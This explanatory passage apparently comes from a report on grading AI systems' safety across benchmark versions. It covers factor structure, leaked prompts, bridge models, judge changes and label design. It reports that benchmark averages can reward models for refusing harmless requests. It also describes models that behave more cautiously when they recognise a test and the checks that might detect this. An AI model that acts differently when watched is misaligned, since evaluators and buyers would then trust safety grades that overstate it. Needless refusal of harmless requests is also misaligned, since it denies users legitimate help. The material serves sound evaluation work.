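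In *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026) come closest to providing a joint scale for safe behaviour. They collected answers from 192 models to 5,255 questions across eight safety benchmarks. They estimated each model's level on each benchmark, then looked for common factors behind the eight sets of levels. One factor explained only 47% of the variation between models, while three explained 77%.

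The three factors are called refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm. The correlation between truthfulness and refusal strictness was only 0.01. Models that did well on two tests of refusing harmful requests tended to do badly on OR-Bench-Hard, which measures whether a model answers harmless questions that look harmful. An average of the refusal tests would therefore reward a model for refusing everything, as AILuminate's score does.

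The third factor is the least convincing. It rests on AdvBench and Health-ORSC, the only two of the eight benchmarks that the researchers scored by matching strings of text, so it may partly reflect the scoring method instead of a kind of safety. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues caution that the factors' names summarise statistical patterns and aren't necessarily validated concepts.

This was a single study, not a maintained index, but it suggests that a safety index would have separate scales for refusing harmful requests, answering harmless ones and telling the truth. Each scale would need its own bridge systems or shared questions.

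Epoch AI includes a model only if it has at least four scores between 10% and 90%, because scores near either end give little information about a model's level. In year 3, all ten of the invented AI systems responded safely at least 96% of the time, so none of those results would count. A safety index would need tests on which good systems still fail fairly often, such as jailbreaks or difficult tasks for agents.

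### What breaks the link

Leaked prompts do more damage when they link two tests than when they appear in only one. Suppose the owner reuses old prompts in a new test, and developers have trained their systems on those prompts. The systems' true safety level is 4, so they should fail 1.8% of the shared prompts, but they fail only 0.7%, and the owner wrongly concludes that their level is 5. They also fail 11.9% of the fresh prompts, so the owner estimates the difficulty of those prompts as 3 when it is 2. Every system that takes the new test is then rated one level too high, even if its developer never saw the leaked prompts.

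According to Ghosh and colleagues, prompts can leak when they come from public sources that developers already use for training, when suppliers sell the same prompts to several customers, and when developers of hosted systems record them during the test. AILuminate's organisers avoid public sources and forbid suppliers to resell prompts, but recording is harder to rule out. The risk grows each time a prompt is reused, and linking the old and new tests depends on reusing prompts. As a precaution, the test's owner can hold back some old prompts of the same kind that no hosted system has ever received. If systems do much better on the shared prompts than on these, the shared ones have probably leaked.

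A system that recognises it is being tested can also distort the comparison. Since 2025, developers and outside testers have reported that leading models sometimes mention in their reasoning that they are being tested. If a system behaves more cautiously when it recognises a test, its score will make it look safer than it is. Scores on the old and new tests stop being comparable if systems recognise one test more often than the other, which is likely when the old test is famous and the new one is not.

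Fonseca Rivera and colleagues simulated this by telling models that they were under evaluation and should be as cautious as possible. When the instruction applied to every prompt, the estimated safety level rose by a median of 1.69. With a slope of 1, that increase would cut a 10% violation rate to about 2% and raise the grade from D to B on the invented scale.

They then tried to detect the models from their answers alone. One check, set to wrongly flag 10% of genuine models, looks for improbable patterns, such as failing easy prompts while passing hard ones. It detected at least 90% of runs in which models were extra cautious on only some prompts, but just 35% of runs in which they were extra cautious throughout. Comparing a model's level with its own earlier result detected 84% of the runs with extra caution throughout.

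That second check is of limited use to a label's owner, because a new system has no earlier result and an updated system's score may have jumped because it is safer. The models in the experiment were also following an instruction, so the results don't show that the checks would catch a model that had learned to hide the change.

Bridge systems, the models run on both the old and new tests to link their grades, can become unavailable. Once a developer shuts down a hosted model, nobody outside the company can run it on a new test. Models with downloadable weights are more dependable choices because evaluators can keep a copy, though these models may not be among the top scorers.

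A hosted model can also change while its name stays the same. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues show how an owner could check by comparing a model's answers to 500 chosen questions with answers collected earlier. Across 16 hosted models, the method correctly identified 13 of 14 distinct ones. The other two listings seemed to be the same model under different names, and the method didn't separate them.

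A change of judge is the easiest change to correct for. Ghosh and colleagues plan to keep improving AILuminate's judges, which will change the scores. If a new judge wrongly flagged 0.1% of safe responses instead of 0.5%, the measured violation rate of a nearly perfect system would fall by about 0.4 percentage points with no change in its behaviour. If the benchmark's owner has stored every response, they can run the new judge on the old responses, even after the developer has retired the model. But stored responses can't show how that model would have answered new prompts.

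### What the label should show

A label that has been through a change of test needs more than a letter. For the newer system in the worked example, it could give these details, on the package or one click away:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Grade | C |
| Test | Version 2, run in March 2027 |
| Score | 4.7% unsafe responses |
| Conversion note | About 0.7% on version 1 (likely range 0.4% to 1.2%) |

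The date here is the day of the test, not the retrieval date used in AILuminate's rules. Readers can use the score to apply a different standard or to check how close the system is to a grade boundary.

The conversion note needs a range because errors add up. The range in the table assumes that each test has 1,000 independent prompts and that one older system serves as the bridge between them. It crosses the 1% boundary between A and B, so the owner couldn't say which grade the system would have earned under version 1. With ten similar bridge systems, the range would narrow to about 0.5% to 0.9%, which is an A throughout. The narrower range still assumes that the new test is harder by the same amount for every system. If some systems are unusually weak against jailbreaks, the true uncertainty is larger.

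The note should give a converted score rather than a converted grade, because a company could advertise "equivalent to an A" without the range, and buyers wouldn't be able to tell that the letter was an estimate.

### Regrading old systems or letting grades expire

When a new version of the test comes out, the owner has to decide what to do with the old grades. Regrading every system on the new scale lets a buyer compare all of them at once. The owner can do this by running each system on the new test or by converting its old score. Conversion takes little effort and works for retired models, but it gives systems grades for a test they never took. It also works worst for the systems that made the new test necessary, because those with no failures on the saturated test would all get the same converted grade, although they might differ widely on the new test.

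Letting old grades expire, as Euro NCAP does with its car ratings, avoids inventing a precise conversion between the old and new tests. But when a system's grade expires, a company still using it loses that information about it, and some people will take "no current grade" to mean "unsafe".

AILuminate's rules come closer to making grades expire, since developers must call results from retired versions obsolete. Ghosh and colleagues also restrict new results from a retired version, which developers may use only internally or in scientific papers that also report results from the newest benchmark. Without a rule like this, a developer could run the easier old test on a new system and advertise a new A grade.

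The two approaches suit different systems. The owner can run the new test on every system still on sale before launching the new grades, so that buyers never have to compare a version 1 letter with a version 2 letter. Grades for withdrawn systems can expire but stay in a public archive with their version and score. Researchers studying progress over several years can use the archive and the estimated difficulties, because a margin of error does less harm in research than on a label.

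Shorter tests would make retesting cheaper, but they aren't precise enough for assigning grades. Spagliardi and colleagues closely reproduced one benchmark's ranking with six of its 5,694 questions, choosing each question according to a model's earlier answers. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues used a fixed set of 25 questions to estimate models' full scores for refusal strictness, with a typical error of 4.7 percentage points. That error is larger than the three points that A and B together cover on the invented scale. An owner could still run a short test after every update and order a full one when the answers change.
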